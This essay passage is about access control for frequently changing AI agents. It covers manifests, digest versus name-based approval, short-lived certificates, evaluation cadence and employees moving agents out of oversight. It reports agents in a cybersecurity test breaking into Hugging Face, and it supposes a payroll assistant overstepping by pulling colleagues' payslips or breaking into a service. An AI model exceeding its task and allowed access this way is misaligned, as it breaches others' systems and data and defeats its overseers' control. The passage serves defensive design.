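**The company deploys the right agent, but the agent exceeds its task.** In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Even a manifest that correctly described their software, weights and instructions would have given no warning of the break-in. An evaluation might have given one, but only if it had put the agents in a similar situation.

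If the payroll assistant couldn't explain Omar's low pay, it might exceed its task in a less dramatic way, by requesting the payslips of everyone on his team to compare them. The ticket would block this. But if an agent looks for a flaw in the payroll service and breaks in, there is no request for the service to check. To prevent that, the company has to restrict which machines the agent can reach, keep other credentials away from it and watch what it does.

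### Granting access when the agent changes every week

The payroll service could list the digest of each manifest it accepts, or it could accept any agent named `payroll-assistant`. Digests give the service more control, but its owners have to update the list whenever an agent changes. If a company has 20 agents that each change once a week, and each agent calls ten services, the services' owners have to make 200 updates a week, and they will probably stop reading the changes they approve.

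With named identities, the release system makes one decision for each new version, or 20 a week. But if the team behind the assistant can change the prompt without a new review or evaluation, the payroll service can learn very little from the name.

A company that chooses digests should list the digest of the whole manifest rather than separate digests for its parts. Approving two models and three prompts separately allows six combinations, and the company may have tested only three of them. A prompt that works well with one model may cause trouble with the other.

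Combining the two methods would suit most services. The payroll service could accept the name for ordinary requests but require the certificate to include the manifest's digest, which it would record with each request. If Tuesday's version turned out to reveal bank details, the service could block only that version, and the service's owners could look up every record that version had read. For rare and serious actions, such as changing the account that receives someone's salary, the service could accept only listed digests and require a person's approval.

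If an agent changes often, its certificates should expire within hours, so that an old version loses access soon after the company replaces it. Companies can also use the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard that Otsuka and colleagues describe. Under this protocol, the system that issues credentials notifies services as soon as it withdraws one.

Evaluations are harder to speed up. If a test takes three days and the team changes the prompt every two days, the company never has a result for the version it is running. It could run a short set of tests on every change and the full set once a month, and give fewer permissions to versions that have passed only the short set. If the company rents its model, it should also ask for a fixed version and repeat some tests every day, because the provider may change the weights between the company's releases.

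Stricter rules can also lead people to avoid the system that enforces them. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when a company blocks agents without approved credentials, employees who find those agents useful may move them to places where nobody logs or checks what they do. A clerk whose agent stops working after every prompt change could download the payslips herself and paste them into a public chatbot. The payroll service could detect only that an employee had read records she is allowed to read.
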